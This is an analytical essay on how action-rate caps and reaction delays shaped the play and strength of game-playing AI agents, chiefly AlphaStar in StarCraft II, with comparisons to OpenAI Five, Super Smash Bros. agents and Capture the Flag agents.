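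Agents often scored best when they chose actions at an intermediate rate. In a simulated moon landing, they scored −166 when they chose a new action at every step, 2 at every eighth step and −121 at every 64th. In balancing a pole on a cart, their score rose from 170 to 240 when they chose at every fourth step, then fell to 10 at every eighth. The best rate varied by task, and in swinging up a pendulum, choosing less often brought no clear benefit. All these agents learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, so they could not make up for a harder problem by practising longer.

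Later work supports the same trade-off. *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that agents need more experience to learn when they act more often. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) notes that halving the time between actions doubles the number of decisions in a task of the same length, and that standard guarantees about how fast an agent learns become worse.

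AlphaStar's training budget may have made this worse, because the ablation limited training by steps rather than games. An agent that acts twice as often uses twice as many steps per game, so it plays half as many games before training stops. If agents with looser caps did act more often, they had a harder problem to learn and fewer complete games to learn it from.

The choice of test opponents may also have favoured the agent with the normal cap, because it faced opponents much like those it had trained against. The agent with no cap had trained against equally fast copies of itself, but its test opponents presumably had the normal cap. Some of what it had learned, such as how to survive very fast attacks, would have been of little use against them.

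Longer training would help to separate these explanations. Agents with looser caps should catch up if they were only undertrained, but if fast micro had drawn them away from other strategies, more practice could make them rely on it even more. Without that test, the ablation doesn't show that an uncapped AlphaStar would have been weaker after the full 44 days. It also doesn't show that the normal cap was the best one, since the peak could be anywhere between half and double that level.

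### Caps imposed after training

Vinyals and colleagues trained all these agents under the caps they tested. In a separate experiment, they had an agent trained only to imitate human replays play against itself under limits from 0 to 200 percent of the normal cap. They report that the normal cap did not affect its performance. This is probably because the agent had copied the pace of human players and seldom needed more than 22 actions in five seconds.

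The finished imitation agent seldom reached its cap, so raising the limit at that stage should have made almost no difference to its strength. Training under a doubled cap, however, produced an agent 129 points weaker. This is another reason to think that looser caps made agents weaker by affecting their training.

A tight cap should also do more harm when an agent has had no time to adapt to it. Suppose the agent in the example has always had ten actions and is suddenly limited to five. It still tries to give all ten orders, and the software accepts only the first five. If the orders come in random sequence, the agent collects 50 on average, compared with 84 for an agent that has learned to put the most valuable orders first. In the worst case, the five least valuable orders come first and it collects only 16. The agents rated 1,536 at half the cap and 1,419 at a quarter had time to learn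 what to leave out.

AlphaStar's two experiments can't measure this difference, because they also differ in how the agents learned and whom they played. A direct test would impose the 10 percent cap on the finished normal-cap agent and compare it with the agent trained under the 10 percent cap, using the same opponents for both.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to such a test, although its budget limits the total cost an agent may incur, not the number of its actions. The experiment compared models trained on episodes that all started with the same budget with models trained on episodes with varied budgets, and tested both on new budgets. In a navigation task called DarkRoom, the models trained on a single budget earned lower returns and incurred higher costs through the end of the test. Their training data covered only 179 of 400 combinations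 of remaining budget and remaining goal, while the varied data covered all 400. An agent trained under a single cap may likewise have little experience of running short, and training under a range of caps could reduce how much its performance drops when someone later tightens the limit.

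## Did capped agents waste fewer actions than people do?

AlphaStar wasted a much smaller share of its actions than its human opponents did in the 2019 games, but the cap was probably not the main reason. Much of what StarCraft II counts as waste comes from playing with a screen, mouse and keyboard, which AlphaStar did not use. The cap also seems to have been high enough that AlphaStar could have wasted as much as people do.

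### The share of effective actions

Dividing effective actions per minute (EPM) by total actions per minute (APM) gives the share of actions that the game counts as effective. Vinyals and colleagues published average APM and EPM for human players and for the final version of AlphaStar, which played 30 online games with each race. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages.

| Race | Player | APM | EPM | Effective share | Redundant actions per minute |
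|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 92% | 17 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 174 | 67% | 86 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 91% | 18 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 165 | 71% | 69 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 81% | 48 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 205 | 65% | 112 |

People acted faster than AlphaStar with every race, but all of their extra actions were redundant. Human Terran players took 60 more actions a minute than AlphaStar but 9 fewer effective ones. Both AlphaStar and the human players had their lowest share of effective actions with Zerg, so playing that race probably produces more redundant actions.

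How much these shares tell us depends on which actions the game's filter removes. The gaming site Icy Veins says EPM counts an action only when it achieves something by giving a command, while TechTerms describes it as APM without redundant actions. These definitions differ on selecting a unit, which gives no command but is often a necessary step.

AlphaStar's figures suggest that the filter keeps a selection if an order follows. When AlphaStar gives a targeted order to newly selected units, the APM counter goes up by three, including one for the selection. If the filter removed every selection, at most two-thirds of the actions counted for such orders could be effective.

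The filter also lets through actions that take almost no effort or thought. The highest human APM with Zerg was 4,199, and the highest EPM was 4,166. EPM can't exceed APM, so if the game measured both over the same length of time, it counted at least 99 percent of the actions as effective when EPM peaked. Korzekwa notes that with modified settings a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 times a minute, which is the most likely source of such figures.

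### Why people spam

StarCraft players call their redundant actions "spam". In his second match against AlphaStar, MaNa reached 615 APM over five seconds near the start of the game, when there was little to do. Korzekwa found that MaNa was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either an order. Korzekwa didn't know why, but suggested MaNa might have been warming up his fingers, keeping himself busy or trying to watch two things at once.

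Actions that a player uses to watch two things at once are not entirely wasted. A person often has to select a building to see what it is producing. Every observation AlphaStar receives includes the progress and production queue of each of its buildings and the current orders of each of its units, so it doesn't need to select something just to check on it, or repeat an order in case the first click didn't register. The human figures probably overstate waste because the filter can remove a selection that gave the player useful information.

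Spam also does a person very little harm in quiet moments. A player cannot save unused clicks for a later battle, so spamming beforehand takes nothing away from it except perhaps through fatigue. Extra clicking did no clear harm in Korzekwa's small test, but Korzekwa did not try to keep it up during combat, so the test suggests only that spam is harmless when a player has time to spare.

The online games fit this pattern. Dividing the 99.9th percentile of EPM by the 99.9th percentile of APM gives 85 percent for human Terran players, 81 percent for Protoss and 76 percent for Zerg, all well above the human averages. AlphaStar's figures are 88, 94 and 80 percent, so the gap between it and people is much smaller at high speed than on average. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the moments with the highest APM may not be those with the highest EPM, and held keys raise both.

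Spam also distorted DeepMind's first comparison of AlphaStar with professionals, because rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's average APM. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quoted DeepMind as saying that AlphaStar's average APM was "significantly lower than the professional players", although its actions might be more precise.

MaNa's average of 390 actions a minute is a better comparison, but it includes spam too. If 71 percent of his actions were effective, the same share as for the human Protoss players online, he took about 275 effective actions a minute, almost the same as AlphaStar's total of about 280. DeepMind's comparison therefore did not show that AlphaStar had won with fewer useful actions than its opponents.

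### Did AlphaStar learn to spam?

AlphaStar began its training by imitating human replays, so it could have learned spam clicking from them. Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic of the December 2018 matches, argued that this explained the program's superhuman speed. In Boing Boing's summary of his argument, AlphaStar could not unlearn the habit. DeepMind then had to loosen the cap, and AlphaStar developed strategies that depended on very fast bursts of actions.

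In Pietikäinen's account, spam uses up the agent's allowance. Suppose an agent can take 20 actions in five seconds and habitually spends 12 of them on repeated clicks. It has eight left for useful orders, and may play too badly to learn much from its games. With a limit of 40, the same habit leaves it 28 useful actions, and if it later stops the repeated clicks, it can use all 40 to control its army.

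In Pietikäinen's account, the spam only explains why DeepMind set a high limit, and AlphaStar won battles with the useful actions that fit under it. So it doesn't matter to this account that spam itself achieves nothing. Korzekwa found no spam clicking in AlphaStar's fastest moments of combat, which is consistent with this but doesn't show why DeepMind chose the limit.

DeepMind's Vinyals agreed with part of the argument. He said after the matches that the agents were often "very spammy" because of imitation learning. They repeated move orders, gave workers unnecessary commands and flicked the camera back and forth early in the game. He said AlphaStar's effective APM was substantially lower than its total.

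But Vinyals explained the size of the cap differently, saying that DeepMind took its values from human statistics. This doesn't make the cap fair, because human APM includes spam. At the average shares of effective actions for Protoss players online, a person at 600 APM would make about 420 effective actions a minute and AlphaStar about 550. So a cap based on human APM can favour an agent that wastes fewer actions than people do, even if nobody raised the cap to make room for spam.

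David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, pointed out that reinforcement learning could also adjust the waits AlphaStar had copied from people, so if clicking less won more games, the agent could learn to do it. But training also penalised AlphaStar when its choices differed from those of the agent that imitated people. Vinyals and colleagues used this penalty to keep AlphaStar exploring a wide range of human strategies, but it could also have preserved people's bad habits.

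DeepMind could have reduced spam in other ways, by removing clicks with no effect from the replays before training or by subtracting a small amount from the agent's reward for each action. Because these options existed, it's less likely that DeepMind had to use a high cap, although this doesn't show that DeepMind tried them.

The best evidence for Pietikäinen's view is Vinyals's remark that early agents trained with very low APM "did not micro at all". They may have used up their few actions on spam. But the limits may have been too low for any agent to control a battle, or the agents may have been at an early stage of development. Vinyals gave no figures to help decide between these explanations.

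The 2019 version is evidence that AlphaStar didn't need a loose cap. DeepMind (2019) worked with TLO to tighten the limits, and AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster, the top league. The agent trained only to imitate people played as well under the new cap as without one, so the habits it copied can't have used up too much of its allowance.

The 2019 cap, however, counted only non-duplicate actions. If repeated clicks counted as duplicates, they didn't count toward the cap, and DeepMind could lower it without making AlphaStar give up that kind of spam. Pietikäinen was right that AlphaStar learned to spam, but there is no good evidence that this forced DeepMind to set the first cap so high.

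### Did the cap make AlphaStar efficient?

AlphaStar would probably have had a higher effective share than people even without a cap, because of how it controls the game. Its high share in 2019 therefore may not show that it learned to waste fewer actions because of the cap.

AlphaStar cannot press the wrong key or let a mouse slip, so it never spends actions correcting those errors. It can still give pointless orders, and Vinyals thought that some apparent misclicks came from imitation. MaNa also switched back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them orders. AlphaStar can't do this because it selects units only as part of an order.

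The same format may have kept this kind of spam out of AlphaStar's training. DeepMind converted human replays into the actions available to the agent, and those actions include no obvious equivalent of a selection that led to no order. Vinyals's examples of learned spam fit this explanation, since all of them involve orders or camera movements. The converted replays may therefore have made the players AlphaStar copied look more efficient than they were.

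The 91 percent figure also makes AlphaStar look more efficient than it was, because the game leaves camera movements out of APM. By Liu's count, these were about a third of the Protoss agent's actions, so the figure covers only the other two-thirds or so. If AlphaStar moved the camera needlessly, it used up part of its cap without lowering its effective share.

Reinforcement learning may also have removed some waste, because AlphaStar was trained to win and a useless order can delay a useful one. The agent gives one order at a time and waits at least one game step before its next observation, so training could favour fewer useless orders in a fight even without a cap.

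A rough calculation suggests that the cap did not force AlphaStar to waste so few actions. It waited an average of 370 milliseconds between actions, so it took about 162 a minute. If 32 percent were camera movements, the other 110 were orders, which produced the Protoss agent's 205 APM, or about 1.9 counted actions per order. Human Protoss players made 51 more redundant actions a minute than AlphaStar. To match them, AlphaStar would have needed about 27 more orders a minute, which would have raised its average from between 13 and 14 actions every five seconds to about 16, below the cap of 22.

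This calculation uses averages from different sets of games, and one of the unpublished limits over longer periods may have been stricter. The cap could still have discouraged waste in busy stretches, when AlphaStar came close to 22 actions, but not in quiet ones, because unused actions did not carry over beyond the five-second window. A high share of effective actions, averaged over whole games, is therefore weak evidence that the cap changed how AlphaStar played.

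The cap's exemption for duplicates weakens that inference further. If it covered the same repeated orders that the EPM filter removes, avoiding them didn't leave AlphaStar any more actions to use, so the cap can't explain why it issued so few. How far the exemption and the filter overlap is unknown.

Comparing the 2018 and 2019 versions doesn't settle the question either. The 2018 version had a looser cap and, by Vinyals's account, took many ineffective actions, while the 2019 version took few redundant actions outside Zerg. That fits the idea that a tighter cap reduced waste, but DeepMind also added the camera, changed the training and trained the agents for longer. It published no average EPM for the 2018 version, so even the size of the change is unknown.

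Vinyals and colleagues released replays of all of AlphaStar's online games, which may provide more evidence because they include games by the version trained only by imitation. If that version had an effective share of about 90 percent, the interface and the format of the training data would explain most of the gap between AlphaStar and people. If its share was closer to 70 percent, reinforcement learning must have removed much of the waste, though not necessarily because of the cap.

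Only a comparison across caps could isolate the cap's effect. The agents in the ablation would suit this comparison, but Vinyals and colleagues reported only their ratings. If scarcity makes agents waste fewer actions, the share of effective actions should rise as the cap tightens. A share that stays about the same at every cap would mean that AlphaStar's efficiency came from something else.

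## Did capped agents save their actions for decisive moments?

AlphaStar acted fastest during battles in its December 2018 matches, while MaNa acted fastest when almost nothing was happening, at least in the game Korzekwa examined most closely. Korzekwa took this to mean that AlphaStar was saving actions for important moments, but its ordinary pace was slow enough that it could use a full burst in a fight without saving any. Nobody has published the same measurements for an uncapped version.

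### The matches against TLO and MaNa

All ten December games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO normally plays Zerg, so Protoss was his second race. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind. They faced a different agent in each game, each trained to favour its own mix of units. MaNa's opponents had trained for an extra week, and in internal games agents of that generation beat TLO's opponents 94 percent of the time.

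DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, when it also released the replays. A StarCraft II replay lists every command both players gave, and anyone can play it back in the game, so outsiders could count AlphaStar's actions themselves.

### Where the fastest moments fell

Korzekwa compared the five MaNa games with 15 tournament games between professionals. To find fast players, Korzekwa asked StarCraft fans on Reddit for names and collected 51 replays. Korzekwa left out most of them because the files no longer opened, the games repeated a player, race pairing or map, or the sample already seemed large enough. The program Scelight plotted each player's APM in five-second blocks. Korzekwa noted each player's three highest blocks and two to four more from fights, then watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting during each peak.

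In the second MaNa game, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. AlphaStar's highest APM over five seconds was also lower, at 495 to MaNa's 615. MaNa peaked early, while switching between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the fight that probably won it the game.

In that fight, AlphaStar's army was pushing into MaNa's base with ranged ground units and flying units that can lift an enemy off the ground and disable it. AlphaStar moved its units in with separate orders, keeping them close together and away from exposed spots. It aimed their fire at MaNa's most vulnerable units first and used the flyers to disable others. Once most of MaNa's army was dead, it attacked his workers, which gather the resources for everything else. Throughout, it gave a few orders at its own base to keep production going.

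Korzekwa wrote that the agent seemed to "reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" until it could use those actions to destroy enemy forces.

The other games had similar peaks. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. Its peak was almost 500 or higher in every game against MaNa. The professionals' combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and one of them won a tournament game with a combat peak of about 215.

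These figures are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye what counted as a fight, and because Scelight seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the blocks are only five seconds long. A more basic limitation is that Korzekwa looked at peaks, which show when AlphaStar was fastest. The study doesn't report what share of all its actions went into battles, and a claim about saving depends on that share.

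### Did speed win the matches?

DeepMind's announcement credited the victories to better micro and macro decisions, not to click rate, reaction time or AlphaStar's view of the whole map. It cited AlphaStar's low average APM, its average reaction delay and the strong internal results of the version with a camera.

Critics replied that an average is of little use when a few seconds can decide a game. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who had followed professional StarCraft, reported that viewers saw AlphaStar's APM reach 900 and 1,500 on screen. These numbers are much higher than Korzekwa's, probably because the game's display can count one of AlphaStar's orders as three actions. Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose critique Boing Boing quoted, argued that AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution".

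DeepMind acknowledged AlphaStar's faster bursts of effective actions in a clarification five days after the broadcast, but left its conclusion about decision-making unchanged.

The fourth MaNa game drew some of the strongest complaints. AlphaStar had built an army of Stalkers, which shoot from range and can teleport a short distance. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups and made hit-and-run attacks with all three at once until it had worn down and killed every Immortal. To do the same, a person would have had to move the camera between the groups and pick individual Stalkers out of a crowd.

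In a public Q&A after the broadcast, MaNa said there had been few crucial decisions, so he attributed his loss to AlphaStar's mechanical execution. He said unit control was the best part of its play and that it came out ahead whenever the two armies were about the same size.

Irpan gave AlphaStar's judgment more credit and was impressed by its sense of when to advance and when to pull back. Irpan also pointed out that much faster bots were nowhere near professional level. In *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II*, Peters, Esfandiari and West later found almost no relation between speed and rating among bots that had no human speed limit. Across 798 games, the bots averaged 3,465 APM, and the correlation between APM and rating was 0.15, compared with 0.65 among people.

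So speed alone could not have won the matches. But without its speed, AlphaStar could have lost to MaNa, and Korzekwa concluded that its advantage in combat was large enough to substantially influence the result. DeepMind's averages don't count against this. The camera version's internal results don't either, because an agent using a camera can still act in bursts.

DeepMind's later ablation gives its position some indirect support. An agent trained with 44 actions per five seconds, close to the December allowance of 50, rated lower than one trained with 22, so extra speed evidently didn't guarantee an advantage over other agents. But those opponents also controlled their units with machine precision, and a burst of actions that another agent can counter may be decisive against a person.

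### Was AlphaStar saving actions?

If AlphaStar was saving actions, it must have skipped some it could have taken earlier and so had more left for the fight. The December cap gave it very little reason to do this.

The longest of the four limits covered 60 seconds, so passing up an action more than a minute before a fight didn't let AlphaStar take an extra one during it. Holding back in the last minute could help only if AlphaStar would otherwise have been busy enough to use up the longer limits. At a steady 264 actions per minute, for example, it would have taken 110 actions in the 25 seconds before a fight, leaving 50 of the 160 allowed in any 30 seconds. The five-second limit was also 50, so it could still open the fight at full speed. To have the full 100 actions allowed in a 15-second fight, it would have needed to stay at or below 240 per minute beforehand.

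AlphaStar averaged 180 APM in the second game. Unless it had been unusually busy just before the fight, it already had a full burst available and would have gained nothing by slowing down beforehand. It was probably further below the cap than its APM suggests, because the cap counted each order once, while APM counters can count an order two or three times.

The cap may not have restricted AlphaStar even at its peak, in which case the agent had no need to ration its actions. Its peak rate of 495 APM is about 41 actions in five seconds, below the limit of 50. Scelight's fixed time blocks can split a burst in two, so AlphaStar may have come closer to the limit, but the figures don't show that it reached 50.

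Another, simpler explanation for the bursts is that fights give a player more to do. Early in a game, AlphaStar has a handful of workers and one main building, and after ordering the next worker it may have nothing useful to do for several seconds. In a battle, dozens of units may each need a new order every second or two. If an agent with no cap took every action worth taking, and found two a second in quiet periods and eight in a fight, its APM would jump from 120 to 480. On a graph, this would look the same as saving actions for the fight, even though the agent never held any back.

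AlphaStar's smaller fights fit this explanation. In *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Pietikäinen's critique, one participant said that the fight above 1,200 APM was unusual, and that in most fights, with six to ten units, AlphaStar acted at about the same rate as its opponent but with better clicks. This is one viewer's impression from an APM counter that appeared on screen only occasionally. If it is right, combat alone did not make AlphaStar speed up, and its speed may have depended on how many units it had to control. But an agent that saved actions only for the most important fights would show the same pattern, because the biggest fights are often the decisive ones.

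The contrast with MaNa is weaker evidence than it looks, because his APM peaked during a kind of spam that AlphaStar could not produce. Without those seconds, MaNa's fastest moments might have come in battle too. Combat also limits human APM, since a player can hold down one key while managing a base but has to find and click the right unit in a fight. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts kept a steady APM through most of a match, while novices slowed down in intense or confusing periods. AlphaStar had no mouse to aim, so fights didn't slow it down in the same way.

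During some of its quiet spells, AlphaStar may have been saving money rather than actions, since it could choose to wait until it could afford something expensive. Waiting to afford an army lowers APM before an attack, and the agent would do the same with no limit on its actions.

The cap could also have affected AlphaStar's play indirectly, by influencing its choice of strategy. It allowed twice as high a rate of actions over five seconds as over a minute, which favours strategies that win through short, intense fights over those that need constant attention all over the map. Irpan suspected that AlphaStar's heavy use of Stalkers might work only for a player with superhuman micro. If agents learned to build Stalkers because the cap allowed bursts, then the cap changed how they spent their actions by changing their strategy. But an agent with no cap could control Stalkers at least as well,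 and it might have settled on the same army.

### The slower version on Blizzard's servers

The 2019 version allows a partial comparison because DeepMind had lowered the cap from 50 actions every five seconds to 22. If limiting an agent's actions makes it save them for battle, the effect should have been stronger under this cap.

In the suspected AlphaStar games that Korzekwa looked at, the player's actions per minute (APM) peaked at 380, and those peaks came outside combat. The replays were among dozens posted by people who thought they had played AlphaStar online, partly because their opponent never assigned units to hotkeys. Korzekwa stressed that this was a less careful look than the study of the MaNa games.

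It also didn't capture AlphaStar's full range. Vinyals and colleagues report that the final version's effective actions alone peaked at 571 to 823 a minute, depending on the race, so its total APM must have gone at least as high. Korzekwa may have been looking at games by earlier versions, and Scelight may count actions differently from the game. Korzekwa's observation about combat may not hold for the faster moments in other games.

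The way the 2019 cap counted actions could by itself have made APM peak outside combat. The cap exempted duplicates, so repeating a production order many times may have used little of the allowance, while a fight requires many different orders, each of which would have counted. APM would then be highest during production even if AlphaStar used as much of its allowance in battles as it could. Under this cap, the timing of APM peaks is therefore a poor measure of whether AlphaStar saved actions for decisive moments.

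Vinyals and colleagues also published figures on how much effective actions bunched together, but not on whether the bunches occurred during fights. The table compares the average EPM in the online games with the rate players exceeded only 0.1 percent of the time. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
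| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 2.7 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 3.9 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 2.7 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 4.5 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 3.1 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 6.1 |

People's effective actions were more bunched than AlphaStar's with every race. Holding down keys inflates the human figures, most of all for Zerg, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, AlphaStar doesn't seem to have saved actions for unusually fast bursts later. The cap may have made its pace more even by limiting its fastest bursts. Rock Paper Shotgun quotes Oriol Vinyals as saying the new version never spiked to a level that DeepMind considered statistically too high for a good player.

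The slower version was also less dominant. It reached Grandmaster with every race, but its best rating, 6,275 with Protoss, was slightly below the 6,334 that Vinyals and colleagues calculated for TLO. The December version had beaten TLO five games to none, although he was not playing his main race.

None of these differences can be attributed to the cap alone. The 2019 version had to use actions to move a camera and saw less of the map. DeepMind trained it for 44 days instead of 14, in a league that included agents built to exploit its weaknesses. It played all three races on four maps, against opponents selected by Blizzard's matchmaking system. The camera alone could easily have slowed it in combat without changing how it prioritized its actions.

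### What would settle the question

The cleanest test would compare the share of actions used in battles by each agent in DeepMind's ablation, since those agents differed only in their caps. If the uncapped agent used 60 percent of its actions in battles and the agent with a tenth of the normal cap used 80 percent, the cap would have shifted actions towards battles. If both used 60 percent, the cap would have reduced actions by the same proportion in and out of battles.

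Because speed also affects what happens in a game, the comparison would have to allow for differences between games. A slow agent might avoid fights or lose them quickly, and either would lower its share of actions in battle even if it gave fights priority when they occurred. Researchers could instead show each agent the same recorded situations and compare what it chooses to do. During a fight, an agent that rations its actions should skip a routine chore that an uncapped agent would still carry out.

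The test would need an objective definition of a battle, such as any period in which units are taking damage. It would also need to separate fighting orders from other orders. Peters and colleagues describe a replay tool, Sc2gears, that partly does this by counting every order that spends resources as macro and everything else as micro. Sending an idle worker to a mine would still count as micro, so the tool's split would have to be combined with the timing of battles.

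Existing replays would allow a weaker test. AlphaStar could foresee its own attacks but might not foresee its opponent's. If it was saving actions, its action rate should have dipped in the half-minute before its own attacks but not before surprise ones, and it should have caught up on routine tasks afterwards. A dip would not prove that the cap was responsible, since an agent waiting to gather resources for an army would also slow down. But if there was no dip, it would be hard to argue that AlphaStar had been saving actions.

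Later work has not filled the gap. Peters and colleagues examined AlphaStar's online games and its games against TLO and MaNa. They described "sustained bursts of high APM" but did not separate its actions in combat from the rest. In *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II*, Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026) call for logs of the actions an agent proposes and the actions its limiter lets through, along with results with and without the limiter. They did not keep such records of their own games.

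## What did slower reactions do to OpenAI Five and other agents?

In 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's average reaction time from about 80 milliseconds to about 200. OpenAI saw no change in how the program played, but it didn't publish measurements of the effect on strength. In a faster fighting game, delays of this length made agents much weaker, and the agents recovered part of the loss by predicting what would happen during the delay.

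### How a delay differs from an action cap

A reaction delay makes an agent's actions take effect later but, unlike an action cap, doesn't limit how many it can take, so the agent has nothing to ration. Suppose an agent chooses an action every 50 milliseconds and each action takes effect 200 milliseconds later. If an opponent starts an attack, the agent can choose to block immediately, but the game will first carry out the four actions the agent had already chosen. By then the attack may have landed.

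The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) models delay by making the next state of the world depend on the current state and on an action the agent chose several steps earlier. The agent therefore has to choose actions for a situation it has not yet seen.

An agent can make up for some of the delay in its reactions by predicting what will happen in the meantime. A driver who has already begun to turn the wheel knows roughly where the car will be a quarter of a second later. An agent can also account for its own pending actions, although it can't predict with certainty what an opponent will do. With perfect predictions, it could act as if there were no delay, but it still couldn't take more actions than a cap allows.

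### OpenAI Five's timing

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second. Each of OpenAI Five's heroes was controlled by its own copy of the network, which chose an action every fourth frame, or once every 133 milliseconds. This limited each hero to 450 actions per minute. OpenAI (2018) reported an average of 150 to 170 when it announced the program in June, so the heroes used about a third of the actions available to them.

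The announcement gave an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds, which the frame skip can explain. An event can happen at any point between two decisions. If the program's response took effect one to four frames after the event, the average delay would be 2.5 frames, or about 83 milliseconds. OpenAI didn't publish its calculation.

In July, OpenAI announced that it had raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues describe the timing in the final system, which beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The game ran for four more frames while the network computed each action, so the action was based on the previous observation, not the latest one. A response came 5 to 8 frames after an event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. That delay is four frames longer than the June figure implies, so this was probably the change OpenAI made in July. It also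 saved computing power, because the game and the network could run at the same time.

OpenAI Five could also choose which frame in each group of four to act on. It never learned to use this option, and Berner and colleagues found that acting on the first frame worked better.

OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in controlled experiments. "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" says people probably react more slowly during a Dota game. A player has to spot the event among many others and may need to click on something to inspect it, whereas OpenAI Five received all the available information at every decision. Its reaction time also stayed the same however busy the game became. Comparing the two averages therefore probably understates OpenAI Five's speed advantage.

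OpenAI's only evidence on playing strength is a remark in the July announcement that it had not seen "evidence of changes in gameplay", which it attributed to the program relying more on teamwork and coordination than on reflexes. Berner and colleagues published ablations of several training settings, but not of reaction time.

Match results can't show how much the delay hurt OpenAI Five's play, because it was training throughout and OpenAI kept changing the system and the match rules. After the change, it won two games out of three against a team that OpenAI (2018) placed in the 99.95th percentile of players. Later that August it lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota's main tournament, and the following April it beat OG two games to none. Irpan (2019) thought its reaction times looked more believable in the OG match, but that concerns fairness, not the delay's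 effect on its play. The version that beat OG did nearly all its training after the July announcement, so it had months to adapt to slower reactions.

### Delay and prediction in Super Smash Bros.

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fast console fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent that acted 30 times a second with no added delay. The agent scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of the ten ranked players listed in the paper, the highest of whom was ranked 16th.

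In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) tested how such agents cope with human-like reaction times by queuing each action so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later. They first trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five of the games, while results in Ms. Pacman were slightly mixed. They then trained Smash agents against the game's built-in opponent with delays of up to 250 milliseconds. With longer delays, these agents learned more slowly and finished with much lower rewards.

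These agents could see their own pending actions, so in principle they had the information they needed to allow for the delay, but it was hard to use. With 54 possible actions and six pending at a time, there are about 25 billion possible queues. The best action also depends on which of more than three hundred animation states the character is in, such as jumping, rolling or reeling from a hit. A small error in position can decide whether an attack connects.

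Firoiu and colleagues based their solution on human perception. People can return a tennis serve despite slow reactions because the brain constantly anticipates where moving objects will be. The researchers gave their agent a second network that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action. The agent starts from the last state it observed and runs this network once for each pending action, in order, to estimate the state in which its new action will take effect. It then chooses an action to suit that state. During training, the researchers corrected the predictions against what actually happened and credited each action only with rewards that came after it took effect.

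To test this, they trained three agents with an average reaction time of about 217 milliseconds, the same as OpenAI Five's. One made no predictions, one predicted across half the delay, and one predicted across all of it. Against the built-in opponent, prediction made the agents slightly worse for the same training time, because that opponent is easy to exploit and the extra network slowed training. But when the agents trained against one another, the one that predicted across the whole delay beat the other two by a wide margin.

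Firoiu and colleagues also arranged games against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. The reaction times below are the imposed delay plus the average wait from the frame skip.

| Average reaction time | Prediction | Training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | None | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | Whole delay | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 242 ms | Whole delay | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

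The games against Professor Pro are weak evidence that prediction helps. If it made no difference, the predicting agent would still have taken all three of the wins at 208 milliseconds about 15 percent of the time. The contest between agents is better evidence. Even with prediction, the delayed agents lost more games to Professor Pro than they won, while the undelayed agent of 2017 had won more games than it lost against several players with similar rankings. The delay probably still made the agents weaker, although the two projects trained their agents differently.

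Despite the delay, the agents that faced Professor Pro could send 30 actions a second, or 1,800 a minute. Firoiu and colleagues suggested that an agent able to choose not to act might learn better, because it would have fewer actions to evaluate. AlphaStar's ablation, in which looser caps produced weaker agents, is consistent with that idea.

The agent needed more time to compute its predictions when the delay was longer. At a reaction time of about 308 milliseconds, it could no longer compute them fast enough to play against people in real time.

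### Capture the Flag and Gran Turismo

Two other programs still outperformed people when the programs' delays were at least as long as those in the Smash matches. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained DeepMind agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. Without an added delay, the agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and their tagging accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 48 percent for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people did.

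In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) then trained agents that observed the game 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players beat them 21 percent of the time, and intermediate players 12 percent. People looking for weaknesses to exploit won 30 percent of the time. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, so their advantage no longer came from tagging.

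The 267-millisecond delay adds to the time an agent needs to notice an opponent and aim. If the two times can be summed, the delayed agents responded in about 525 milliseconds, close to the 559 measured for people. That human time is more than twice the 250 milliseconds typical of laboratory tests, which supports Berner and colleagues' caution about comparing OpenAI Five with those tests.

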